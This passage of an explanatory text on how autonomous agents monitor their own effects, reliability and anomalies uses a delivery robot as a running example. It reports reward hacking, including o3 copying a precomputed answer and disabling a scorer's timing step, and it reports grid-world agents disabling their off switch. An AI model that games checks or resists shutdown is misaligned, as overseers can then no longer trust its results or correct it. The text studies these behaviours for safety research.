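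Wilkins and Stathis solve this by including "do nothing" among the agent's actions. A neural network, f, learns to predict the total change in the observation x after an action a. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

outside effect = f(x, ∅)

self-caused effect = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

Suppose a porter is pushing a trolley towards the delivery robot at half a metre per second. The network predicts that the gap will shrink by 1.5 metres if the robot drives forward for one second, and by 0.5 metres if it does nothing. The robot is therefore responsible for 1 metre of the change. For the network to learn to make the second prediction, the robot has to stand still sometimes, in situations similar enough for the network to generalise from them.

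In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the method separated the effect of pushing the cart from that of gravity. In a video game, it separated the movement of a chicken the agent controlled from that of passing cars. It also worked when the agent's view and the platform under it rotated in opposite directions, so that the two effects largely cancelled. The platform's colour made this test easier by indicating which way the platform would turn next.

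The method assumes that outside effects are the same whatever the agent does. If the porter stops when the robot starts to move, the gap shrinks by only 1 metre, and the subtraction attributes 0.5 metres to the robot. That is the correct total effect of its decision to move, but a poor estimate of how far its wheels carried it.

The method also covers only the next observation, and Wilkins and Stathis leave effects over several steps to future work. The robot may not see its tracks until it drives back an hour later. The same comparison can still work over whole mornings. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to make its early trip. If tracks appear on 9 of 10 mornings when it drives and on 1 of 10 when it stays in its dock, driving raises the chance of tracks by about 80 percentage points. The coin toss matters because a robot that stayed in on dry days would confuse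 its own effect with the weather's.

### Why a harmful effect can produce no residual

The robot calculates residuals only for quantities that it both predicts and observes. If its camera faces forward and its world model predicts trip times, the tracks change neither the camera's view nor the length of the trip. The trip takes the predicted 60 seconds, so the residual is zero and the robot will keep making tracks every morning without raising an alarm.

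A backward-facing camera would only partly help. If the model predicts a clean floor, the tracks now produce a residual, but the robot still does not know whether anyone minds them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a robot that observes a scratch it has made on a wall but does not know that the scratch is undesirable. If the delivery robot then repairs its model so that it predicts the tracks, the residual disappears but the harm continues, because a more accurate model gives the robot no reason to stop making tracks.

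Their survey describes several cases in which a machine did its task but caused harm that its model didn't account for. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Designers are more likely to notice a side effect that stops the agent from finishing its task, and most research concerns those that don't.

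The agent therefore has to get the missing information from outside, usually from people. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) compared several ways of collecting it in simulations of box-pushing and driving. An agent could ask a person about randomly chosen actions, accept corrections while it worked, or compare its plan with a demonstration. It then learned to predict a penalty for actions nobody had judged.

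Asking for strict approval, in which a person rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced harm after 500 questions. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severely harmful actions, worked less well because the agent never learned about mild harm. Corrections needed fewer examples but required constant supervision. Demonstrations did not always reduce harm, because they contain no information about situations the demonstrator did not enter. The agent also treated every departure from the demonstration as harmful, although there may be several acceptable ways to act.

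Like the search for regions where a model fails, all these methods need the agent to record something that varies with the harm, such as the time of day.

Automatic checks can sometimes replace a person. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours which can harm an absent team. Without feedback, the rate of harmful favours was 43.9 per cent. It fell to 25.5 per cent when an automatic check reported errors and listed all the recently edited files, and to 20.7 per cent when the check identified the code that had caused the errors. The overall rate of favours rose slightly. Penalising harmful favours also made the agents safer, but partly because they cooperated less. Agents rarely get such feedback while they work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model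 agents when evaluating them.

### Six responses to known harm

Once someone has identified the harm, there are several ways to reduce it. This table applies the main approaches in Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey to the delivery robot:

| Response | What it means for the robot | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the reward | Engineers reward clean floors as well as fast trips | The whole system needs testing again, possibly out of service |
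| Add a penalty | The robot learns from complaints which actions leave tracks | The robot must record features that vary with the harm |
| Forbid changes | The robot may not alter the floor unless a person permits it | It stops working if the harm is unavoidable |
| Penalise departures from a baseline | The robot loses reward when it changes its surroundings | The result depends heavily on the baseline |
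| Preserve other goals | The robot loses reward when it affects its ability to do other tasks | Its model must represent whatever those tasks need |
| Change the surroundings | The caretaker lays a mat beside the mopped area | People must be able to rearrange the place |

The mat is the only response that works even if the robot knows nothing about tracks. It can also eliminate harm that the robot could not have avoided by itself.

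### Limiting harm within an allowance

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's method penalises side effects but gives the task priority. The user sets how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce them, an amount called the slack. The agent first finds the best possible performance, then chooses the least harmful plan that stays within the slack.

Suppose the robot's fastest route takes 60 seconds and the user allows a loss of 20 per cent. The limit is then 72 seconds:

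| Route | Time (seconds) | Tracks | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the wet floor | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Along the edge | 70 | 2 | Yes |
| Around the building | 80 | 0 | No |

The robot takes the 70-second route. The 80-second route leaves no tracks, but it exceeds the allowance.

The alternative is to choose the route with the lowest combined score, time + β × tracks. The robot would then take the edge route if β lay between 1.25 and 5. But the user would have to decide how many seconds of delay one track is worth, which is harder than deciding how late a parcel may be.

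The method can also calculate the smallest allowance that avoids all harm. It disables every harmful action, finds the fastest remaining plan and subtracts the original fastest time from that plan's time. In this example the allowance is 80 − 60 = 20 seconds, or 33 per cent of the original fastest time. If no plan remains, the harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose an allowance. In most of the simulated problems where the agent could avoid harm, the necessary allowance was at most 15 per cent of the task's expected cost.

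A plan with many decisions needs a limit for each one. If γ is the discount factor for later losses and δ is the total allowance, each action may be at most (1 − γ)δ worse than the best action available, so the discounted losses add up to no more than δ. With the researchers' γ of 0.95 and an allowance of 12 seconds, the limit is 0.6 seconds per decision. The robot therefore could not wait 10 seconds for the floor to dry, even though the trip would still take less than 72 seconds.

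Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, acknowledge another weakness, which is that the agent will use the whole allowance for even a tiny reduction in harm. It would choose a 72-second route with one track over a 61-second route with two, though many users would prefer the faster route. The method is also unsuitable for dangerous side effects, because it puts the task first. If every route within 72 seconds endangered someone, the agent would still take one of them.

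### Penalising lost options

Unlike the allowance method, impact penalties are meant to work without examples of harm. They are based on the idea that many kinds of harm, such as breaking a vase or jamming a door, leave fewer things possible afterwards. An agent that preserves its options should therefore avoid much of the harm that nobody listed in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

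total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is how the agent's surroundings were before it acted, or how they would have been if it hadn't, and d measures how much the current state differs from that baseline. The agent accepts an irreversible change if the reward outweighs the penalty, which is d multiplied by β. If β is well chosen, the agent will break eggs when told to make an omelette but walk around a vase when told to cross a room.

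Relative reachability defines d as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = (1/n) Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

The sum covers all n states. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach state s and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a crate can stand in ten positions. If the robot pushes it into a corner and cannot get it out, nine positions are lost and the penalty is 0.9. If the robot pushes it along a wall and six positions remain possible, the penalty is 0.4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could restore the baseline, so it gave both pushes the maximum penalty and the agent had no reason to choose the less damaging one.

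Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure options by how well the agent could pursue other goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, like Wilkins and Stathis's method:

penalty = λ × Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

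Suppose the values of three auxiliary goals are 10, 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it acts. The absolute differences add up to 4, and the values for doing nothing add up to 20. With λ = 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13.

The auxiliary goals can even be random. In small grid worlds, five were enough to prevent the side effects that Turner and colleagues tested. They take this as evidence that an action that hinders one goal usually hinders many. But these worlds contained only a few objects, and the result may not carry over to an office where most random goals have nothing to do with clean floors.

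### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties depend on a baseline, and a poor choice can make the agent behave worse:

| Baseline | What it can lead the agent to do |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Prevent other people's changes. In one simulation, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt put it back afterwards, because the vase would otherwise have broken. |
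| What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignore delayed harm. Placing a vase on the belt changes little at first, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. |

The third is standard for attainable utility preservation, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it for relative reachability. To account for delayed harm, the agent must simulate doing nothing for several steps after its action and compare the result with doing nothing from the start.

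Turner and colleagues gave an agent two steps in which to disable its off switch before it shut down. In a simple case where the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1 before scaling, because an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable it at the second. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their γ of 0.996. Agents that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. But at that setting they never completed their tasks in the other grid worlds, because reaching the goal ended the run, which removed every other option. Agents that simulated nine steps with a perfect model of the world avoided all five side effects in the tests.

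Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent that compares the effects of its actions with the crash would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

The main objection to relative reachability is the amount of computation it requires. The exact method compares every pair of states, so 10,000 states require 100 million comparisons, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that it is impractical beyond simple grid worlds. Attainable utility preservation is easier to compute, but it penalises gains as well as losses. It does so because an agent that avoids being switched off gains options, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The same rule also discourages helpful changes. If the robot's weight happened to free a jammed door, the robot would lose reward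 for making the corridor more useful.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the measure of difference and the strength of the penalty are all hard to choose in practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty strength, λ, while the agent works, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This should reduce the guesswork, but the guarantees cover only outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable.

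Neither penalty helps with an effect that the agent's model does not represent. If the delivery robot's states do not include the condition of the floor, a clean corridor and a dirty one are the same state, and the penalty for tracks is zero.

### Using a helpful side effect

Self-driving cars in Boston had the opposite problem. Their developers had programmed them not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not leave the street. According to the survey, the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. The developers later added this knowledge. An agent that monitors itself might discover such effects through its own experiments.

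Suppose the delivery robot drives down the left side of the corridor and arrives after 50 seconds. The residual is −10 seconds, or two standard deviations. About one normal trip in 44 is that fast by chance, so the robot should first repeat the manoeuvre, making ten trips on the left and ten on the right in random order. If the averages are 50 and 60 seconds, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

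The robot then looks for the conditions under which the shortcut works. It finds that a motion detector on the left wall opens the far door before the robot gets there, and that the detector is on only during office hours. The robot therefore will not rely on the shortcut at night.

Before using the effect regularly, the robot has to check for harm. The door might swing towards people coming the other way, or let out heat whenever the robot passes. The robot can't detect either problem from trip times, so it should ask the building's staff or use other sensors.

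If the effect is acceptable, the robot adds it and its condition to the world model, which now includes the rule that driving on the left during office hours opens the far door early. The robot can then use the effect in planning and monitor whether it still holds. If someone moves the detector, trips on the left will take 60 seconds again, and the robot will have a residual of +10 seconds, where the old model would have produced none.

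### Opportunity and reward exploitation

Agents can also raise their reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. This is reward exploitation, often called reward hacking. Turner and colleagues mention a program that learned to volley a Pong ball indefinitely because this exploited the system that estimated its reward.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a more recent case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3, a language model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a calculation. A scoring program checked the answer and measured the time. o3's code found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed. It also disabled a step that the scoring program needed to time the calculation properly. The recorded result was excellent, but o3 had not written a faster program.

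The delivery robot could stumble on something similar. Suppose its reward depends on the arrival time recorded by the door sensor, and driving on the left makes its metal tray reflect the sensor's beam. The sensor then registers an arrival 10 seconds early. Compare this with the shortcut:

| | Door opens early | Sensor registers early |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Recorded time | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
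| Residual | −10 seconds | −10 seconds |
| Actual arrival | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |

The residual depends only on the predicted and recorded times. These are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the residual can distinguish the two. More trips will not help, as with the clock that ran fast. The reflection may even have conditions as clear as those of the open door. Once the robot adds either effect to its model, the residual falls to zero.

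To tell them apart, the robot needs a measurement that the new behaviour cannot affect, such as the time when the recipient takes the parcel. In METR's case, a tester could run the program on a separate computer that does not contain the answer. An agent's own account of how it achieved a result may also help, but it needs checking. An impact penalty might miss the problem, because copying an answer or reflecting a beam need not remove any options.

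A second measurement is useful only if someone has decided what the reward is for. If the building's managers want parcels to arrive sooner, the open door is an opportunity, while using the reflection is exploitation. If they set the time target to keep the robot out of people's way, a robot that opens doors in front of them may also defeat that purpose, even though its parcels do arrive after 50 seconds.

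## Choosing between models by cost and reliability

After a repair, the delivery robot may have several models that predict the same thing, and it has to decide which one to use. Suppose somebody has parked a trolley in the corridor and the robot has to predict whether it can get past. A quick model compares the width of the gap with the width of the robot, while a slow model simulates the whole manoeuvre, including the swing of the robot's rear end.

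### Reliability, average accuracy and confidence

A model's reliability is the probability that its prediction will be adequate in a given set of situations. What counts as adequate depends on the task, so models with the same average error can differ in reliability. Suppose one model of trip times is always wrong by 4 seconds. Another is wrong by 1 second on nine trips in ten and by 31 seconds on the tenth. Both have an average error of 4 seconds. If the receptionist needs the arrival time to within 10 seconds, the first model is always adequate and the second is adequate on 90 per cent of trips. If she needs it to within 2 seconds, the first model is never adequate, but the second is still adequate on 90 per cent of trips.

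A model's reliability also depends on the set of situations over which it is measured. If a model is adequate on 98 per cent of trips over dry floors and 38 per cent of trips over wet ones, and one trip in 20 is over a wet floor, its overall reliability is 95 per cent. That figure greatly overstates its reliability on a morning when the floors are wet.

Confidence is the probability that an agent or model gives for its own prediction being right. It can be too high or too low. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the results:

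P(prediction is right | confidence = c) = c

Ninety per cent of the predictions an agent makes with 90 per cent confidence should be right. If only 70 per cent are, the agent is overconfident. It can check this by grouping its past predictions by confidence and counting the errors in each group.

Calibrated confidence can still be unhelpful. If the robot gives every trip-time prediction 95 per cent confidence, it is calibrated over the year, but its confidence doesn't show that predictions are less reliable on wet floors. Confidence of 98 per cent on dry floors and 38 per cent on wet ones is also calibrated and is much more useful.

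### Adding computing cost to the cost of errors

A simple rule is to choose the model with the lowest total expected cost:

total cost = computing cost + probability of an error × cost of an error

Suppose a wrong prediction about the trolley costs the robot 60 seconds, either because it has to back out of the gap or because it takes an unnecessary detour. The quick model takes 0.1 seconds and is wrong 10 per cent of the time in a straight corridor, but 30 per cent of the time at a bend. The slow model takes 5 seconds and is wrong 2 per cent of the time in both places. In seconds, the costs are:

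| Model | Computing | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, straight corridor | 0.1 | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 6.1 |
| Quick, at a bend | 0.1 | 0.30 × 60 = 18 | 18.1 |
| Slow, either place | 5 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 6.2 |

The robot should use the slow model at a bend. In a straight corridor the quick model is very slightly better, but the slow model is better there too if an error loses the robot more than about 61 seconds. If an error loses it ten minutes, the totals are 60.1 seconds for the quick model and 17 seconds for the slow one.

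The robot can also run the quick model first and use the slow one only when the quick one has low confidence. Suppose the quick model is calibrated and gives 97 per cent confidence in four straight-corridor cases out of five and 62 per cent in the fifth. Its overall error rate is still 10 per cent. If the robot runs the slow model only in the low-confidence cases, and the slow model is wrong in 2 per cent of those, the computing time averages 1.1 seconds and the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. Including the time lost to errors, the total is about 2.8 seconds, less than half the total for either model alone. The saving depends on the quick model having low confidence in the cases where it is often wrong.

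### How much data the choice needs

The robot has to estimate these error rates from experience. If the quick model has made 10 errors in 100 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 6 to 17 per cent. Its total time could therefore be from 3.7 to 10.3 seconds, a range that includes the slow model's 6.2 seconds. The slow model's 2 errors in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, which would raise its total time to 9.2 seconds. From these trials, the robot cannot tell which model is better in a straight corridor.

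Even if the robot knew the slow model's error rate exactly, it would need roughly 125,000 trials to confirm that the quick model's rate was 10 per cent rather than the 10.2 per cent at which the two totals are equal. Running them would waste time, because if the estimates are right, choosing the wrong model adds only a tenth of a second to each decision.

The choice is much clearer at a bend. The quick model made 30 errors in 100 trials there, which gives an interval of about 22 to 40 per cent for its error rate. Even at 22 per cent, its total is 13.3 seconds, well above any plausible total for the slow model.

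### Learning where each model works

The robot needs to know where each model works before it makes a plan. Searching for regions where a model fails is one way to find out. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, instead trained neural networks to predict how far each model's prediction would be from the real outcome. The planner may use a model for a particular situation and action only if the predicted error is below a limit:

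predicted error(model, situation, action) < d<sub>max</sub>

Among the models that pass this test, the planner prefers the fastest. If none passes, it leaves that action out of the plan.

LaGrassa and Kroemer collected training data by having a robot arm carry out plans and recording what happened. They then ran every model on each recorded situation and action, so one real movement supplied a training example for each model. During training, underestimating an error was penalised three times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. If the true error is 6 centimetres, a prediction of 4 has a penalty of 3 × 2² = 12, while a prediction of 8 has a penalty of 2² = 4. They penalised underestimates more because these can make a plan fail on the real robot, whereas overestimates make the planner too cautious.

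The arm had to put a steel rod into a box or a partly closed drawer. It had a physics simulator and two simple models. One simple model assumed that a rod stays rigidly attached to the gripper, and the other represented only the movement of the drawer. The simulator was much slower, and on average it was also less accurate than the better simple model for each action:

| Action | Average error of the better simple model | Average error of the simulator |
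|---|---|---|
| Pick up a rod | 0.4 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Carry and drop a rod | 8.3 cm | 11.0 cm |
| Open the drawer | 2.1 cm | 7.0 cm |

Yet plans made with only the simple rod model often failed, while those made with the simulator often succeeded. The lowest-cost plan often involved picking up the rod by one end. The simple model predicted that this would work, but a real rod pivots in the gripper and usually falls or hits the container. Because a planner searches for the lowest-cost plan, it tends to select situations where a model is too optimistic. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to plan with.

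LaGrassa and Kroemer tested planning from ten starting positions for each task. These are the average planning times in seconds, leaving out attempts that reached the time limit:

| Method | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned conditions, with slow calculations postponed | 0.40 | 3.69 |
| Learned conditions only | 8.98 | 5.27 |
| Simple rod model only | 0.19 | – |
| Simulator only | 31.23 | 103.34 |
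| Random choice of model | 40.00 | 44.36 |

Postponing slow calculations made a large difference in the box task. The planner first looked for a plan made of steps that the simple models could predict, and found one quickly. When it didn't postpone them, it simulated actions that the final plan didn't use. In the drawer task, the planner could combine the two simple models, neither of which covered the whole task. Plans made with the learned conditions were among the most likely to succeed on the real arm.

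The method has weaker guarantees than these results might suggest. LaGrassa and Kroemer prove an upper limit on the plan's cost, but with their settings that limit is 50 times the lowest possible cost for the box task and 100 times for the drawer task. The proof also assumes that the learned conditions are correct. Nothing guarantees this, and the networks were trained on only 26 runs of the box task and 17 of the drawer task, plus altered copies.

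They also set the error limits by hand, at 8 centimetres for dropping a rod into the box and 5 for the drawer. Distance is an imperfect measure of how much an error matters. A rod balanced on the edge of the box may be only a few centimetres from where it would lie inside, but the task has failed. Under the cost rule this would count as a serious error, whereas under a limit in centimetres it counts as a small one.

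### Tracking the assumptions behind a robot's software

A robot can also estimate whether its whole system will complete a task in time. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this by checking the assumptions its designers made. A route planner may rely on obstacles staying still, for example, and a controller may rely on the robot moving straight when told to. The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each assumption they can test. They add progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered, to catch problems that the alignment checkers miss.

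At each moment the robot combines the results of all its checkers into one list of numbers, smoothing the alignment results over time to reduce noise. It then finds the most similar lists from past runs. For each past case, it calculates how long the rest of the task really took compared with the plan:

η = actual remaining time / planned remaining time

The predicted total is then the time already spent plus η times the planned remaining time.

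Suppose the delivery robot is 20 seconds into a trip and its plan allows 40 more. Its checkers report wheel slip. The three most similar past cases have η of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, and their weights, which are larger for more similar cases, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The predicted totals are 64, 80 and 100 seconds. If the parcel is due within 90 seconds, only the first two totals meet the deadline, so the robot's estimated probability of success is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, or 70 per cent.

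Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to a charger, another moving through a grid maze, and a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. In the driving task, they varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and direction. Runs took longer when assumptions were violated more often, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four driving environments. In all three tasks, the alignment checkers distinguished future successes from failures earlier than the progress checkers did.

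A robot benefits from both kinds of checker, as tests with sudden changes showed. When Cao and colleagues added camera noise after 60 seconds of normal driving, the prediction from alignment checkers fell at once, while the prediction from progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. But when a person kept moving blocks away before the arm could grasp them, the checker for moving objects did not work properly, and the alignment checkers wrongly predicted success. The progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

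The main measure in these tests is AUC, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the runs. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC does not show that the probabilities are calibrated. The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, because halving the estimated chance of an error can change which model is cheapest.

The method also takes a lot of work. For the driving robot, the checkers and predictor needed over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove it. Cao and colleagues found that some smaller sets of checkers, such as those for the sensors alone, did almost as well in that task. But overlapping checkers can be useful. During one run of the arm, a slight change in lighting set off the checkers for brightness and for the state of the table, but those that counted the blocks detected no problem, and the robot correctly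 continued to predict success.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) points out that designers can rarely identify and test every assumption behind a complex system. It proposes that an agent also analyse its own decision model to estimate whether it will meet a stated standard, such as finishing within a time limit. This requires fewer handwritten checks but depends on the model being right.

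Another approach is to write the checks while the robot works. *iAm.md* (2026) gives an AI agent a document about the robot it controls, and the agent revises its checks when a failure exposes an unsupported assumption. The agent completed a task in 50.4 minutes with the document, but without it had not succeeded by the 110-minute limit. But a later task that reused the checks took 94.5 minutes, and the trials were too small to show how much effort the approach would save in general.

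### Learning from safe runs

Assumption-alignment tracking can predict how long a damaged robot will take only if it has examples of runs with damage, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Cao, Crandall and colleagues therefore trained detectors only on normal runs (*Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*). Each detector learns the region that contains most of the normal checker results, and the anomaly score of a new result is its distance from that region.

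The researchers compared four ways of drawing the region. The detectors distinguished normal from abnormal conditions with AUCs of 0.959 to 0.968 for a simulated driving robot and 0.893 to 0.932 for a real arm. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many settings and reported only each detector's best score. Choosing settings this way requires abnormal data, which a designer with only safe runs would not have.

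This kind of detector can flag abnormal conditions but can't measure how much they matter. The driving robot took 96 seconds on average under normal conditions, 105 with its speed altered, and 254 with camera noise. The altered speed hardly justifies an interruption, though the camera noise may. Cao and colleagues suggest that a few abnormal examples could identify the type of problem. When they added camera noise during a run, the checker results moved closer to a stored example of camera noise but not to an example of altered speed.

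This evidence is preliminary, and some types look very similar. One measure of how far apart two conditions are equals 1 when they overlap completely. It was 1.02 for camera noise alone compared with camera noise plus a steering fault, although adding the fault raised the average time from 254 to 300 seconds.

### What monitoring costs

All this checking takes resources that the robot could use for its task. Kennedy proposes measuring the overhead of a meta-level by the processing time it adds to running the object level alone and by how much it interferes with the task. Interference includes harm from wrong interventions, such as learning something irrelevant.

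Both costs belong in the decision whether to monitor at all. If p is the probability of a fault on a trip, d the chance of detecting it, and f the false alarm rate, then

benefit per trip = p × d × saving − cost of checking − (1 − p) × f × cost of a wrong intervention

Suppose one trip in 500 has a fault, the robot detects 90 per cent of faults, and each detection saves 10 minutes. Detection then saves an average of 1.08 seconds per trip, while checking takes half a second. If the false alarm rate is 0.27 per cent and each false alarm wastes one minute, false alarms take another 0.16 seconds, so monitoring saves about 0.4 seconds per trip overall. But if each false alarm starts 20 minutes of needless retraining, false alarms waste 3.2 seconds per trip and the robot would be better off without the monitor. Faster checks would not change this, because the false alarms alone would waste more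 time than detection saves.

An agent can reduce processing by using a simple test to decide when to run a more demanding one. In Kennedy's scheme, a meta-level can start collecting a more detailed trace after it detects an anomaly. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) similarly uses a fast statistical test to compare observations with the model's predictions. The agent makes a full assessment of its chances of success only when the two disagree. The paper demonstrates this in a simulated delivery task.

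If a full assessment takes 2 seconds and the delivery robot makes one every metre, it will spend two minutes on assessments during a 60-metre trip. If it instead runs a quick test every metre, which takes 0.01 seconds and triggers a full assessment one time in 20, the total falls to 6.6 seconds. But if the quick test misses a problem, the robot won't make the full assessment.

### When a check is worth making

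Computer scientists who work on anytime algorithms have studied when to run checks. These algorithms can give an answer whenever they stop, but usually give a better one if they run longer. An agent using one has to decide when to stop computing and act. If it knew exactly how fast the answer would improve, it could choose the stopping time in advance. When the rate of improvement varies, pausing to check how good the answer is can be worthwhile, but it also takes time.

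Suppose the delivery robot's route planner finds a good route, which takes 60 seconds to drive, within 2 seconds on 60 per cent of trips. On the others it has only an 80-second route by then, but it always finds the good one within 6 seconds. A check after 2 seconds takes half a second and reveals which route the planner has. The average total times are:

| Policy | Average planning and driving time |
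|---|---|
| Always stop after 2 seconds | 70.0 seconds |
| Always stop after 6 seconds | 66.0 seconds |
| Check after 2 seconds, then continue if necessary | 64.1 seconds |

The check is worthwhile here because its result can change what the robot does. If the planner found the good route within 2 seconds on 99 per cent of trips, always stopping at 2 seconds would take 62.2 seconds on average and checking would take 62.5, so the robot should skip the check. The check would also be less useful if it sometimes misjudged the route.

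When there are many possible times to check, the calculation requires dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. For each moment and each level of answer quality, the agent compares stopping, continuing without a check, and continuing until a later check. To make these comparisons, it needs a record of how quickly the algorithm's answers usually improve. Designers generally compile this record in advance.

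Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, apply dynamic programming to tasks that must finish by a deadline. They can construct the optimal rule for monitoring a task from a model of how long it takes, what it costs to run and what meeting the deadline is worth. An agent without such a model can learn the same rule from experience by temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning.

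### Reliability in new situations

All these methods estimate reliability from past results, so their estimates are weakest in new situations, where the robot needs them most. For example, before the robot first uses its quick model at a new kind of bend, it has no direct evidence of how reliable the model is there. Even after three uses without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 63 per cent, so the model's expected total time could be anywhere from 0.1 to 38 seconds.

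Cao and colleagues' driving robot shows how this can go wrong. In training, the researchers had varied how strongly its wheels pulled to one side, on a scale from −2 to 2. In one test they damaged the motors mid-run, setting the pull to −4.5, and the robot drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The checkers reported the violated assumptions, but the robot kept predicting that it would finish in time, and its estimated probability of success fell only after a substantial delay.

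Part of the problem is that the method always finds some past cases to compare with the present situation. It scales their weights to add up to 1, so three equally distant cases each get a third of the weight, however little they resemble the present situation. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first prediction is correct. One of its inputs is the average distance to the most similar past cases. This should help when the present situation is unlike anything in the training data, but the second assessment also has to learn from past cases how much to trust a prediction at a given distance.

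Switching to the slow model does not help if both models leave out the same thing. On a wet floor, the quick and slow models might both be wrong half the time about whether the robot can get past a trolley without sliding into it. Their real totals would then be 30.1 and 35 seconds. If asking a person takes 20 seconds and gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, the total is 20.6 seconds, so the robot should ask. But a robot that uses its error rates from dry floors will calculate totals of 6.1 and 6.2 seconds for the two models, so it will not ask.

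A robot can guard against this by assuming a higher error rate the further a situation is from its experience. But if the robot can't detect the water before it starts to slide, the wet floor will look familiar and the robot will still choose the quick model.

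## Detecting anomalies while normal behaviour is still being learned

All the methods so far compare new behaviour with a record of past behaviour, so they assume that a healthy robot behaves much the same over time. This assumption fails while the robot is still learning, because its behaviour changes even in a corridor where nothing else does.

As the robot's policy improves, the robot enters situations that the record doesn't cover. If it learns to drive closer to the left wall, its world model will have few examples from there, and the residuals will rise although nothing is broken. Elsewhere the residuals shrink. Suppose that trips take 90 seconds in the first week, with a standard deviation of 15, and 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 once the robot has learned the corridor. A three-standard-deviation rule based on the first week accepts anything from 45 to 135 seconds. It will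 miss a later fault that adds 20 seconds to every trip, because most trips will then take about 80 seconds.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline does not change after the robot records it, so it can raise false alarms when the robot improves. Suppose the baseline trip time averages 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, and the robot then learns a shortcut that averages 45 seconds. The lower alarm limit, three standard deviations below the baseline average, is also 45 seconds, so about half of all trips raise a false alarm, or 20 a day. A frozen baseline can also hide a fault. If a slipping belt adds 15 seconds to the shortcut, trips take 60 seconds again and look normal.

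A rolling baseline follows the robot's recent behaviour. With a weight of 0.01 for each new trip x, the average m changes as follows:

m<sub>t</sub> = 0.99 m<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.01 x<sub>t</sub>

This baseline adapts to the shortcut fairly quickly. The gap between the old average and the new one halves every 69 trips, and the robot raises about 18 false alarms in total, nearly all in the first 100 trips.

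But the rolling baseline accepts a slow fault just as readily. If a worn bearing adds 0.02 seconds to each successive trip, the baseline follows the slowdown at a constant distance:

gap = slowdown per trip / weight = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 seconds

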